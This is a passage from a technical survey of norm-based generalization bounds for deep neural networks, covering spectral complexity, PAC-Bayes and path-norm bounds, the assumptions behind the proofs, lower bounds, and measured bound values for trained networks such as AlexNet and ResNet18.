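The proof also controls the length of the vector $Au$ directly, instead of the spectral norm of each noise matrix. This removes the factor $\ln(Lh)$, but for a general network it adds a factor of $h$. The bound that Yi and colleagues derive from a diagonal $A$ has $L^2h^2$ where the 2017 bound has $L^2h\ln(Lh)$, because the squared length of a noise vector adds up all $h^2$ entries, whereas the squared spectral norm of the same noise, as a matrix, grows only like $h$. For five layers of width 1,024 the new bound is about 11 times larger, ignoring constants. Yi and colleagues describe it as tighter for deep networks and looser for wide ones, but even at a width of 10 it is tighter only beyond about 2,200 layers.

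Assuming more about the network gives larger gains. If the noise affects the output only through $K$ directions per layer, where $K$ is the number of classes, the factor becomes $L^2K$. With ten classes and the same five layers, the bound is about 30 times smaller than the one from 2017. The $K$ directions come from the derivative of the output with respect to the layer's weights. This derivative generally changes from input to input, but the condition on $A$ must hold for every input at once. Yi and colleagues therefore say that each bound holds for networks whose response to noise is compatible with the chosen $A$, and that other networks need the diagonal version.

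For convolutional layers, the framework uses the norm of the filter, so a filter that acts at many positions counts once. For residual networks, each layer contributes $\|W_i\|_\sigma+1$ to the product, where the 1 comes from the connection that copies the input forward. All of these versions still contain a product over layers.

### Five identity layers of width 1,024

A ReLU network with five weight matrices, each the identity of width 1,024, returns its input with the negative coordinates set to zero. The product of the spectral norms is 1, and the product of the Frobenius norms is $32^5\approx3.4\times10^7$. With zero reference matrices, the Euclidean norms of each matrix's rows add up to 1,024, so the spectral complexity is $5^{3/2}\times1{,}024\approx11{,}400$.

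The table compares this network with others of the same shape whose five layers are all equal and have spectral norm 1. The last column is the PAC-Bayes counterpart of spectral complexity, without its logarithm. The values for the random matrix are approximate.

| Each layer | Frobenius norm | Sum of row lengths | Product of Frobenius norms | Spectral complexity | PAC-Bayes counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
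| Identity | 32 | 1,024 | $3.4\times10^7$ | 11,400 | 11,400 |
| Random Gaussian entries | 16 | 512 | $1.0\times10^6$ | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| Nine ones on the diagonal, otherwise zero | 3 | 9 | 243 | 101 | 1,070 |
| Every entry $1/1{,}024$ | 1 | 32 | 1 | 358 | 358 |
| A single entry of 1, otherwise zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 358 |

Spectral complexity is about 2,900 times smaller than the Frobenius product for identity layers, but larger for the two kinds of rank-one layer.

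Much of the gain for identity layers disappears once we include the constants. With 60,000 examples, inputs of length 1 and limits fixed in advance, the main term of the covering bound is about $280{,}000/\gamma$. The peeling bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir gives about $1{,}000{,}000/\gamma$ for the same norms, although that theorem covers only networks with one output. This network's scores lie between 0 and 1, so its margins are at most 1 and both bounds are vacuous.

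Identity layers are the worst case for spectral complexity with zero reference matrices, because they attain the upper limit of $L^{3/2}h$. If we ignore logarithms and take $B/\gamma=1$, counting parameters through the VC dimension gives a smaller number, $\sqrt{PL}=Lh=5{,}120$. Neyshabur and colleagues found that, under such favourable conditions, their own bound can beat the VC bound only if the Frobenius norm of each layer is well below $\sqrt{h/L}$ times its spectral norm. That threshold is about 14 for this network, and the identity's Frobenius norm is 32 times its spectral norm. They conclude that norm-based guarantees can beat parameter counting only if the weights have special structure, such as low rank or many similar units.

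*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* builds a bound that moves between the two kinds of counting. It measures each layer by the sum of the $p$-th powers of its singular values (the stretching factors of the matrix), which tends to the rank as $p$ approaches zero and equals the squared Frobenius norm at $p=2$. The product of spectral norms appears under the square root to the power $2p/(p+2)$ instead of 2. At $p=0.5$, a norm product of a million contributes a factor of about 16 to the bound. The bound holds for all $p$ at once, so one can choose the best value for each layer after training. In exchange, the bound includes the width as an explicit factor. For the five identity layers, the limit $p\to0$ gives about 7,200, again ignoring logarithms.

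If we take the identity as the reference matrix for every layer, all the differences $W_i-M_i$ are zero, and so is the spectral complexity. There is nothing to learn when the class contains only the reference network, and Hoeffding's inequality already covers a single predictor fixed in advance. The residual version of the PAC-Bayes bound by Yi and colleagues also gives zero if we write each layer as the identity plus a zero matrix.

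The full theorem's bound does not reach zero on a finite sample, because of the grid. With the stated constants and 60,000 examples, the $1/L$ terms alone contribute about $230/\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, this contribution falls below 1 only at around 14 billion examples. Most of it comes from the grid spacing. Making the steps for the layer norms a hundred times finer reduces the main term to about $1.1/\gamma$ and raises the confidence term only from 0.06 to 0.08.

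A network close to the references has a proportionally smaller spectral complexity. Suppose training moves every row of every layer by 0.01 from the identity and leaves the spectral norms close to 1. The row lengths of each $W_i-M_i$ then add up to 10.24, and the spectral complexity is about 115, a hundredth of its value with zero references. One must fix the references before seeing the data, but can name several candidate sets and divide $\delta$ equally among them. Ten candidate sets add only $\ln 10\approx2.3$ to the $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the bound.

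## What the proofs assume, and what lower bounds show

The theorems of the last two sections hold for every data distribution, but they assume independent examples and a plain network with a suitable activation. Some of these conditions are easy to meet or work around, but others fail for the residual networks and transformers now in common use.

### Independent examples of limited length

The ghost-sample swap and McDiarmid's theorem both require the training examples to be independent. The peeling and covering steps between them treat the training inputs as fixed, so they work for any inputs.

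Data augmentation breaks the assumption that training examples are independent. If a training set contains ten crops of each of 50,000 photographs, the 500,000 images are not independent, and the $n$ in the bound is 50,000. Using 500,000 would make the main term look about 3.2 times too small. Text also breaks the assumption, because the words of a document depend on one another. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, relate their bound to a rule of thumb for language models, about 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They warn that their theorem does not predict this ratio. The theorem also assumes independent examples, and the tokens of a document are not independent.

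The limit $B$ on input length is a smaller problem. The peeling proof by Golowich and colleagues uses only the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. The PAC-Bayes proof needs the limit for new inputs too, because it compares the trained network with noisy copies of it on examples outside the training set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so its length is at most about 55. Dividing every image by this maximum reduces $B$ to 1, but $W_1$ must then be about 55 times larger to compute the same function, so $B$ times the norm product stays the same.

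### Activations, biases and reference matrices

Both the peeling and covering proofs assume a Lipschitz activation. Peeling uses this assumption in the contraction inequality, and covering uses it to limit how fast errors grow. A Lipschitz constant above 1 multiplies the bound at every layer. The GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in transformers, has a maximum slope of about 1.13, so 49 layers of it multiply the bound by about 380.

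The covering proof also assumes $\phi(0)=0$. It bounds the distance between $\phi(z)$ and $\phi(0)$, which equals the length of $\phi(z)$ when $\phi(0)=0$. The sigmoid equals one half at zero, so a layer of 1,024 sigmoid units outputs a vector of length 16 even if all its weights are zero. Subtracting one half from the sigmoid fixes this but introduces a bias in the next layer.

The theorems are for networks without biases, but a bias can be treated as a weight on a constant input. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, append a 1 to the input and give each matrix except the last an extra row that passes the 1 to the next layer. Their norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights, so every matrix with the extra row has a norm of at least 1. With Frobenius norms, the extra row adds 1 to the squared norm. In the earlier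 example of five layers with norm 3 and inputs of length 1, the extra rows and the longer input make the peeling bound about 1.75 times as large.

The peeling proof for Frobenius norms moves the length of each row outside the activation, which requires $\phi(cz)=c\,\phi(z)$ for $c\ge0$. The ReLU has this property, called *positive homogeneity*, but tanh and the GELU do not. Without it, the worst case may no longer put all the weight on a single unit. Given the input 1, one tanh unit with weight 10 outputs about 1. A hundred tanh units with weight 1 together have the same Frobenius norm, but their outputs form a vector of length about 7.6. Golowich and colleagues' bound for limited row sums avoids the problem because it tracks only the largest sum that any one unit can produce. The covering proof does not need homogeneity either, but the PAC-Bayes proof uses it to give all layers the same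 spectral norm.

The reference matrices must not depend on the training examples, because the covering proof uses one cover for all the weights near the reference. If we could choose the matrices after training, we could pick the trained weights, and the spectral complexity would be zero even for a network that had memorised random labels. We can, however, use weights from earlier training on separate data. For a fine-tuned network, the correction factor then depends on how far fine-tuning moved the weights.

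### Convolutions, residual connections and normalisation

A convolutional layer fits the plain form, because it multiplies its input by a matrix that repeats the same filter at every position. The repetition inflates some norms. For example, a filter applied at 784 positions gives a matrix whose Frobenius norm is 28 times the filter's. For convolutional networks, *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* uses the full matrix only for the spectral norms in the product and otherwise uses the filter, as the framework of Yi and colleagues does.

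A residual block computes $z+h(z)$, where the *branch* $h$ is a small network. If the branch has Lipschitz constant $s$, the block contributes a factor of $1+s$, as in the PAC-Bayes bound for residual networks, with the 1 coming from the copied input. The product over blocks therefore cannot fall below 1. For a hundred blocks, it is about 2.7 when $s=0.01$ and about 13,800 when $s=0.1$.

Normalisation layers are harder to handle. They rescale the signal to a standard size, in the simplest case by dividing a vector by its length. This function has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero. For example, it maps 0.001 and $-0.001$ to 1 and $-1$, which increases the distance between them a thousandfold.

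Cheng and colleagues study networks that normalise the output of each residual block. They assume that the vector entering each normalisation has at least some fixed positive length for every input and every allowed setting of the weights. Requiring this for all allowed weights is a strong assumption. If a branch may have Lipschitz constant 1, it can compute $h(z)=-z$, which makes the sum $z+h(z)$ zero. If the branch's Lipschitz constant is at most $s<1$ and $h(0)=0$, the condition holds after the first layer, because the incoming vector $z$ has length 1 and the sum therefore has length at least $1-s$.

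Their alternative adds a small constant $\epsilon$ inside the normalisation, as practical code does. Dividing by the square root of the mean square plus $\epsilon$ gives a slope of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ at zero, about 316 for $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. This is finite, but multiplying this worst-case slope over ten layers gives $10^{25}$. The actual slope of a trained network whose signals stay away from zero would never come near this figure.

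Cheng and colleagues use their complexity bound to show that adding a residual block to a trained network lowers its error on new data if the guaranteed gain exceeds twice the complexity term. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, test loss first fell and then rose as the networks got deeper. The main experiments measure gradients and test loss, not the complexity term, so they do not show whether the guarantee applies to any of the trained networks.

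Normalisation layers can also make the raw norm product arbitrary. If one directly follows a weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by 10 makes the norm product ten times larger but leaves the network's output unchanged. A meaningful bound therefore has to fix the scale of each matrix first.

### Attention

In a transformer, each token is a vector, and an *attention* layer replaces it with a weighted average of all the token vectors. To compute the weights, the layer takes dot products between the tokens, exponentiates them, and divides by the sum of the results so that the weights add up to 1.

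Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when tokens can have any length, and two tokens are enough to see why. Let them be single numbers $a$ and $b$, and set all the layer's own weights to 1. The new value of the first token is

$$\frac{a\,e^{a^2}+b\,e^{ab}}{e^{a^2}+e^{ab}}.$$

At $a=0$ its slope in $a$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{b^2}4$. The slope is 25.5 for $b=10$ and 2,500.5 for $b=100$, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs. The first token affects the weight on the second, and when the second token is large, a small change in that weight changes the output a lot.

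If the tokens have length at most $R$, the constant is finite but can grow like $R^2$. Normalising the tokens before each attention layer limits their length, so transformers need the same step that complicates the proofs for residual networks. A norm-based proof that passes errors from layer to layer has to limit the length of the tokens or use a different form of attention. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* cites both norm-based and parameter-counting bounds for transformers.

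### Rescaling and the path norm

In a plain ReLU network, moving a factor from one whole layer to another changes neither the function nor the norm product. Multiplying the weights entering a single unit by $c>0$ and dividing the weights leaving it by $c$ also preserves the function, but it can change the norm product. For example, suppose a network has one input, two hidden units and one output, with every weight equal to 1. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the norm product is 2. If we multiply the weight entering the first unit by 10 and divide the weight leaving it by 10, the norms become $\sqrt{101}$ and $\sqrt{1.01}$, and their product rises to 10.1.

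The bound for the second set of weights is five times larger, but both sets define the same function, so the smaller bound applies to both. We can therefore rescale the units of a trained ReLU network to make the norm product as small as possible before computing the bound. For a network with two layers and one output, Neyshabur and colleagues showed in 2015 that the smallest product of Frobenius norms is the sum over hidden units of the Euclidean norm of the incoming weight vector times the absolute value of the outgoing weight.

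The path norm, from the same article, does not change under either kind of rescaling. The sum of absolute path products defined earlier is the case $p=1$ of

$$\Big(\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{\text{edges }e\text{ on the path}}|w_e|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $w_e$ is the weight on edge $e$. A path through a unit uses one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, so the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel. In the example, the path norm with $p=1$ is $1+1=2$ before the change and $10\times0.1+1=2$ after it. It also ignores weights that do not matter. A weight of 1,000 entering a unit with no outgoing connections increases the norm product but contributes nothing to the path norm.

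A network with 784 inputs, five weight matrices, width 1,024 and ten outputs has about $9\times10^{15}$ paths, but we can compute the path norm without listing them. For $p=1$, we replace every weight by its absolute value, remove the ReLUs, feed in a vector of ones and sum the outputs.

Since the smallest path norm equals the smallest product of largest row sums, Golowich and colleagues' bound for row sums also holds with the path norm ($p=1$) in place of the product. The path norm also applies to networks that are not plain stacks of layers. If a ReLU follows the addition in a residual block, the skip connection is a set of edges with weight 1. The original article's bound holds for any such graph, though it includes a factor of 2 for every layer except one.

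However, the path norm can be large for networks that do not stretch their inputs. For example, suppose a network has five square weight matrices of width 1,024 with perpendicular columns and every entry equal to $\pm1/32$. Each matrix has spectral norm 1, but the path norm to a single output is $32^5\approx3.4\times10^7$. Neyshabur and colleagues also point out that reusing hidden units cannot reduce the smallest path norm needed to represent a function, because some representation with that norm has each hidden unit feeding only one later unit. This is at odds with the usual view that deep networks benefit from sharing features.

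### The product in worst-case bounds

A bound for a whole class must hold for its worst member, so if the class can fit random labels, there is a limit to how much a better proof can tighten the bound. Bartlett and colleagues obtained a lower bound on Rademacher complexity by showing that ReLU networks can represent linear predictors. The first layer computes $\phi(a\cdot x)$ and $\phi(-a\cdot x)$, where $\phi$ is the ReLU. The middle layers pass both values on unchanged, and the last layer outputs their difference, $\phi(a\cdot x)-\phi(-a\cdot x)=a\cdot x$. The first and last matrices have spectral norms $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$ and $\sqrt2$, and the others have norm 1. The product is $2\|a\|$, so the class of networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $r$ contains every linear predictor with $\|a\|\le r/2$.

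As printed, their theorem puts the complexity of this class at $c\,\|X\|\,r$ or more, for some constant $c$. This cannot be right. With inputs of length $B$, the formula gives $cBr\sqrt n$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases, although no network in the class has a score above $Br$. The article defines Rademacher complexity as an average over the $n$ examples, but the end of the proof leaves out the $1/n$. With it restored, the lower bound is

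$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n\ge\frac{c\,\|X\|\,r}{n},$$

or $cBr/\sqrt n$ when all the inputs have length $B$. The lower bound that Maiale and colleagues prove for ReLU networks with limited row sums also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The average length of a signed sum of vectors is at least $\|X\|/\sqrt2$, so we can take $c=1/(2\sqrt2)\approx0.35$.

The same lower bound holds if we limit the product of the Frobenius norms to $M$. This class contains $\pm M\phi(w\cdot x)$ for every unit vector $w$, computed by a network with one active unit per layer. Since $w\cdot x=\phi(w\cdot x)-\phi(-w\cdot x)$, one of the two ReLU terms must fit the random signs at least half as well as $w\cdot x$ does. For the five layers of norm 3 with 60,000 inputs of length 1, the complexity is at least 0.35, and the upper bound is 3.6. A better proof could therefore reduce the upper bound for this class by at most a factor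 of about ten.

A lower bound on the complexity of the scores does not by itself rule out a good guarantee for classification, because the ramp loss ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. But we can rule it out directly. Take $n$ perpendicular inputs of length $B$ with any labels $y_i=\pm1$. The vector

$$a=\frac{\gamma}{B^2}\sum_iy_ix_i$$

has length $\gamma\sqrt n/B$ and satisfies $a\cdot x_i=\gamma y_i$, so it fits every label with margin $\gamma$. Passing this predictor through five ReLU layers in the way described above multiplies the Frobenius product by $(\sqrt2)^5\approx5.7$. For $n=60{,}000$, $B=1$ and $\gamma=10$, the product is about 13,900, and five layers with a Frobenius norm of 6.8 are enough to reach it. If the labels are coin tosses, some network in this class has zero ramp loss on the training set and a test error of one half. No proof can give the class a bound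 below one half that holds for every distribution.

This argument works only with at least as many input coordinates as examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so its images cannot all be perpendicular. Neyshabur and colleagues' lower bound uses far fewer dimensions. Their inputs are all $n=2^D$ vectors with $D$ coordinates of $\pm1$, and their two-layer network has one hidden unit for each vector. Each unit is active only for its own vector, and its outgoing weight sets the label.

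Each hidden unit needs a bias of $-(D-1)$ for this to work, but the article leaves the biases out of the norm. Without biases, $f(x)-f(-x)$ is linear in $x$ for any two-layer ReLU network, so such a network cannot produce every labelling once $D\ge3$. Including the biases raises the Frobenius product from $n\sqrt D$ to about $nD$. This changes the conclusion only by a logarithmic factor, and a class with norm product $M$ still needs at least on the order of $M/\ln M$ examples. For $D=16$, the network fits 65,536 points with margin 1 and a norm product of about a million. If the same number of inputs of the same length were perpendicular to each other, a product of 124 would be enough.

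Limiting the total squared weight $S$ does not remove the dependence on the product of norms either, because it allows every function with a Frobenius product of up to $(S/L)^{L/2}$. If $S/L$ is fixed above 1, the capacity grows exponentially with depth.

### Why spectral norms alone are not enough

Suppose we limit the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, which is a row of the layer's weight matrix, but not the number of units. If we replace every unit in a hidden layer with $k$ identical copies and divide their outgoing weights by $k$, the network computes the same function. Each weight in the next layer becomes $k$ weights of $1/k$ the size, so the squared length of each row is multiplied by $k\times(1/k)^2=1/k$, and its length falls by a factor of $\sqrt k$. Neyshabur and colleagues used copying of this kind to show that limits on row length cannot control the capacity of deep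 networks of unlimited width. Limits on the Frobenius norm can, because copying also raises the Frobenius norm of the copied layer by a factor of $\sqrt k$, which cancels the reduction in the next layer.

Golowich and colleagues proved a similar result for spectral norms. Let each training input lie along one of $h$ perpendicular axes, with $n/h$ examples on each axis. Give every example a random sign. The signs on one axis typically add up to a number of size $\sqrt{n/h}$. A diagonal matrix with entries of 0 or 1 has spectral norm at most 1, and it can let through the axes with positive sums and block the rest. The total fit is then of order $h\sqrt{n/h}=\sqrt{hn}$, so the complexity is of order

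$$\frac{B\,r\,\sqrt h}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the class limits the Frobenius norm to 1 instead, the diagonal entries can only be about $1/\sqrt h$ each, and the factor $\sqrt h$ disappears.

For networks with more than one layer, this construction follows the diagonal matrix with a function that returns the largest coordinate. That function is not an ordinary activation, but the factor $\sqrt h$ does not depend on it. For $h=1{,}024$, we can replace the diagonal matrix with one that has a column of zeros for each blocked axis and a column with entries $\pm1/32$ for each open one. We can choose the nonzero columns to be perpendicular, so that the spectral norm is at most 1, and to have at least half their entries positive. After the ReLU, at least 512 entries of $1/32$ remain, and a final row with weights of $1/32$ adds them up to at least one half. The complexity of ordinary ReLU networks is therefore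 at least about $0.2\,Br\sqrt{h/n}$, which is 18 times the lower bound from linear predictors at this width.

The correction factor in spectral complexity must therefore depend on the width, but how strongly is less clear. For five layers of width 1,024, the lower bound is about 6.4 in units of $Br/\sqrt n$, while the covering bound is 11,400 for identity layers, even without its constants and logarithms.

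Golowich and colleagues give a bound that uses only spectral norms and does not depend explicitly on depth or width. They treat the network as an arbitrary function with a limited Lipschitz constant. But for inputs with $d$ coordinates, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so halving the bound would take $2^{784}$ times as many examples.

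### Smaller classes from low rank

The network that produces the factor $\sqrt h$ needs a matrix with about $h/2$ equal singular values, so a class that limits each matrix to a lower rank excludes that network. A matrix of width $h$ and rank $r$ has about $2hr$ free parameters instead of $h^2$. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* gets a sample size of order $hrL^2$ for networks whose matrices have rank $r$, where ordinary parameter counting gives $h^2L^2$. For five layers of width 1,024 and rank 9, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 230,000 examples instead of 26 million.

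Trained matrices are rarely of exactly low rank, but they may have a few large singular values and many small ones. The proof therefore splits each matrix at a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the $p$-th powers of the singular values add up to at most $A^p$. Then at most $A^p/\tau^p$ singular values exceed $\tau$, and the part of the matrix that they form has low rank, so we can cover it by counting its parameters. The remaining part has a squared Frobenius norm of at most $h\tau^2$, and a norm-based cover handles it. With inputs of length 1 and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, the logarithms of the two covers are of order

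$$h\,\frac{A^p}{\tau^p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{h\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Raising $\tau$ shrinks the first and enlarges the second. They are equal at $\tau=A^{p/(p+2)}\varepsilon^{2/(p+2)}$, where both become $h\,(A/\varepsilon)^{2p/(p+2)}$. The error allowed at one layer is inversely proportional to the product of the spectral norms of the layers above it, so the product of spectral norms appears in the bound with exponent $2p/(p+2)$, which approaches 0 as $p$ does.

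The best choice of $p$ depends on the norm product. For example, suppose a layer of width 1,024 has ten singular values equal to 1 and the other 1,014 equal to 0.01. The table gives the layer's contribution to the sample size in millions of examples, omitting logarithms and factors for depth and margin.

| $p$ | Sum of $p$-th powers | Norm product 1 | Norm product 10 | Norm product 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
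| near 0 | 1,024 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 19 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.29 | 2.9 | 290 |

If the product of the spectral norms is 1 or 10, the small singular values considerably reduce the sample size the bound requires. At a product of 1,000, the bound is tightest when it counts all the parameters, and the approximate low rank no longer helps. In the earlier low-rank bound based on Maurer's chain rule, the spectral product appears to the first power at every rank. That bound also contains a constant raised to the power of the depth. The 2025 article estimates this constant at 11 or more, which gives a factor of at least 160,000 for five layers.

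Weight decay gives some reason to expect low rank. In a network without activations, the $L$ layers multiply into a single matrix. The minimum total squared weight needed to produce a given matrix is $L$ times the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power $2/L$. With two layers, this minimum is 4 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 1, and also for one with singular values 2 and 0. With ten layers, it is 20 for the first matrix and about 11.5 for the second, so weight decay favours the second, which has rank 1. Related results hold for networks with activations under particular conditions, but they concern the rank of the signals more directly than the rank of the weights.

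The rank-based bounds usually work best with zero reference matrices, because subtracting a random initial matrix from a low-rank one would leave a matrix of full rank. For spectral complexity, the usual advice is instead to set the reference matrices to the initial weights, which makes the correction factor smaller.

The same article shrinks the class in a second way. For each layer, it replaces the spectral norms of the layers below with the length of the longest signal that reaches the layer on the training set, which is usually much shorter than the product of norms allows. The spectral norms of the layer and those above it remain in the bound, because the proof still has to control how much these layers can magnify an error.

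## The size of the bound on trained networks

The lower bounds above concern whole classes of networks, including networks that nobody would train. Whether the norm product is useful in practice depends on the weights that training produces.

### AlexNet with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues published the first such measurements alongside their theorem. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few training examples. They kept the step size at 0.01 and used no weight decay or other regularisation. They trained once on the true labels and once on random ones, tracking the generalisation gap and the product of spectral norms throughout.

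The product of norms tracked the generalisation gap closely, but the Euclidean length of the whole weight vector did not. However, the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth, and the resulting curve fell.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, approaches zero only as the margins grow without limit. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower this loss by scaling up its scores, which makes its weights larger. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that the final norm therefore depends mostly on how long training ran. Comparing the norms of two networks means little unless we also account for their margins.

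Bartlett and colleagues also compared datasets, using margins divided by spectral complexity and the size of the data. These scaled margins were far larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. MNIST with random labels had smaller scaled margins than CIFAR-10 with true labels, and slightly smaller ones than CIFAR-10 with random labels. This ordering is sensible, but CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 categories, had scaled margins about as small as those of CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though a network trained on true CIFAR-100 labels can beat chance on new images.

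Weight decay had little effect on the scaled margins. In a separate test, the same random noise changed the predicted label for 5.86% of the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, but for 0.04% of images with large margins.

The figures use the preprint's correction factor, which uses the sum of absolute entries instead of the row lengths. Bartlett and colleagues repeated the experiments with the row lengths and with the Frobenius norm, and the results hardly changed. We would expect this if changing the norm multiplies every network's complexity by a similar amount.

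All of this evidence concerns order and trend. To plot the gap against the norm product, they rescaled the norm curves so that the two curves for random labels met. They used the theorem to compare margin distributions and did not report the bound's value for any network.

### Random labels, bad minima and extra width

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran three further tests. They divided each norm by the 5th percentile of the margins on the training examples, because the smallest margin depends too much on a few unusual examples. They trained every network without weight decay until its cross-entropy loss was below 0.0001, so that all the networks were trained to about the same point.

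In the first test, they trained a version of the convolutional network VGG on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with true or random labels. They computed the product of Frobenius norms, the product of spectral norms, and the path norms with absolute and with squared weights. All four measures were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the number of examples. A good measure should behave this way, because a network has to memorise each extra random label separately but can often predict an extra true label from the others.

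The second test used only networks that fit the same 10,000 correctly labelled images perfectly, which makes it harder than the first. To make some of them generalise badly, Neyshabur and colleagues added a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images to the training data. Larger confusion sets led to higher test error and larger norms. However, the networks also had to memorise the confusion set, so the experiment still compares networks that fitted different amounts of random labelling.

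The measures failed the third test, which used only true labels and varied only the width of two-layer networks trained on MNIST. Networks with 32 hidden units already fitted the training set, and the test error continued to fall as the width increased. The norm measures also fell up to 128 units. Above 128 units, the product of Frobenius norms and the path norm with absolute weights rose, and the spectral norms rose somewhat above 512 units.

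The path norm with squared weights did better, but only because the plots left out the factors that depend on width. Their bounds for this path norm and for the spectral norms both include the number of hidden units. Going from 128 to 1,024 units multiplies the number of examples each bound requires by eight, unless the norms fall enough to compensate. They concluded that none of the measures could explain the improvement with width.

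### Numerical values

*The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (Pitas, Loukas and colleagues, 2019) computes the architecture-dependent part of the PAC-Bayes bound for three standard image classifiers, treating the whole norm-dependent part as about 1, which is a best case. It also derives a tighter version for convolutional layers, which depends on filter size and the number of channels, but not on image size. The table divides the paper's values by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, 60,000 for MNIST and about 1.28 million for ImageNet.

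| Network | Data | PAC-Bayes bound of 2017 | Convolutional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 8.8 | 0.28 |

These numbers leave out constants and logarithms, but the older bound is vacuous in all three cases even before the norms are included. Pitas and colleagues call the assumption about the norms unrealistic and state that, with the norms of trained networks, their own version is still vacuous by several orders of magnitude.

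More recent computations on trained networks also give very large bounds. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, evaluated a norm-based bound from Galanti and colleagues (2023). For a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.5%, the bound on the error rate was about 3.1 million. For ResNet18, a residual network, on CIFAR-10, the test error was 5.84% and the bound was $3.8\times10^{19}$. If that bound shrank like $1/\sqrt n$ and the norms stayed the same, it would take about $10^{39}$ times as many examples to reduce it to 1. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) likewise describes most existing norm-based bounds as vacuous.

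The path norm avoids some of the looseness of the norm product because rescaling individual units does not change it. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the path-norm bound to networks with biases, skip connections and max-pooling, which makes it computable for ordinary ResNets on ImageNet. For ResNet18, the bound on the gap in cross-entropy loss is about $0.12$ times the path norm. It is therefore informative only if the path norm is below about 10, but the pretrained network had a path norm of $1.3\times10^{30}$.

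For ResNets with 34 to 152 layers, the path norm exceeded the limit of the 32-bit number format, about $3.4\times10^{38}$. The corresponding products of row sums must be at least as large, because Gonon and colleagues proved that the path norm never exceeds them for these networks too. With squared weights, the path norm of ResNet18 was only 250, but the known bounds for that version reintroduce the layer widths as factors.

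They also repeatedly removed the smallest weights from ResNet18 and retrained it. Test accuracy was higher than the full network's for the first 11 rounds, and after 19 rounds the path norm had fallen to about $10^{17}$. Good accuracy on ImageNet therefore does not require a path norm of $10^{30}$. It is an open question whether another training method could reduce the path norm to 10 without losing accuracy.

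### Where the excess comes from

Two different things can make the spectral bound large. The scores of a ReLU network form a vector of length at most $B\prod_i\|W_i\|_\sigma$, so no margin can exceed $\sqrt2$ times this length. With zero reference matrices, and ignoring constants and logarithms, we can write the main term of the covering bound as

$$\frac{BR_W}{\gamma\sqrt n}=\frac{\sqrt2\,B\prod_i\|W_i\|_\sigma}{\gamma}\;\times\;\frac{R_W/\prod_i\|W_i\|_\sigma}{\sqrt{2n}}.$$

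The first factor compares the largest margin that the norms allow with the margin the network has. It is at least 1 whenever some training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$. The second factor contains only the correction factor and the number of examples.

The first factor can be much larger than the network's Lipschitz constant when the layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and ½, and the next has entries ½ and 2. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, but together the two layers leave every input unchanged. For ten such pairs the product of the norms is $4^{10}$, about a million. With ReLUs between the layers, the network returns its input with negative coordinates set to zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

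We can repair this particular example by rescaling the hidden units, which turns every layer into the identity. But rescaling does not help if the directions that the layers stretch are not lined up with the units. Take the pair

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.75\\0.75&1.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1.25&-0.75\\-0.75&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix doubles vectors along $(1,1)$ and halves those along $(1,-1)$, and the second does the reverse, so their product is again the identity. If an input has no negative coordinates, as with the pixels of an image, the ReLUs never switch off, and ten pairs of these layers return the input unchanged. The path norm to each output is nevertheless $4^{10}$, because it sums the absolute values of the path weights, so positive and negative paths do not cancel. Rescaling the units cannot change this value.

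A proof cannot simply replace the product of the norms with the norm of the matrices' product, because the network applies ReLUs between the matrices. Suppose a network has one input, the first layer's weights are 1 and $-1$, and the second layer's are both 1. The matrices multiply to zero, but the network computes $\phi(x)+\phi(-x)=|x|$. Bartlett and colleagues mention networks of this kind as the reason their lower bound has to contain the product of the norms.

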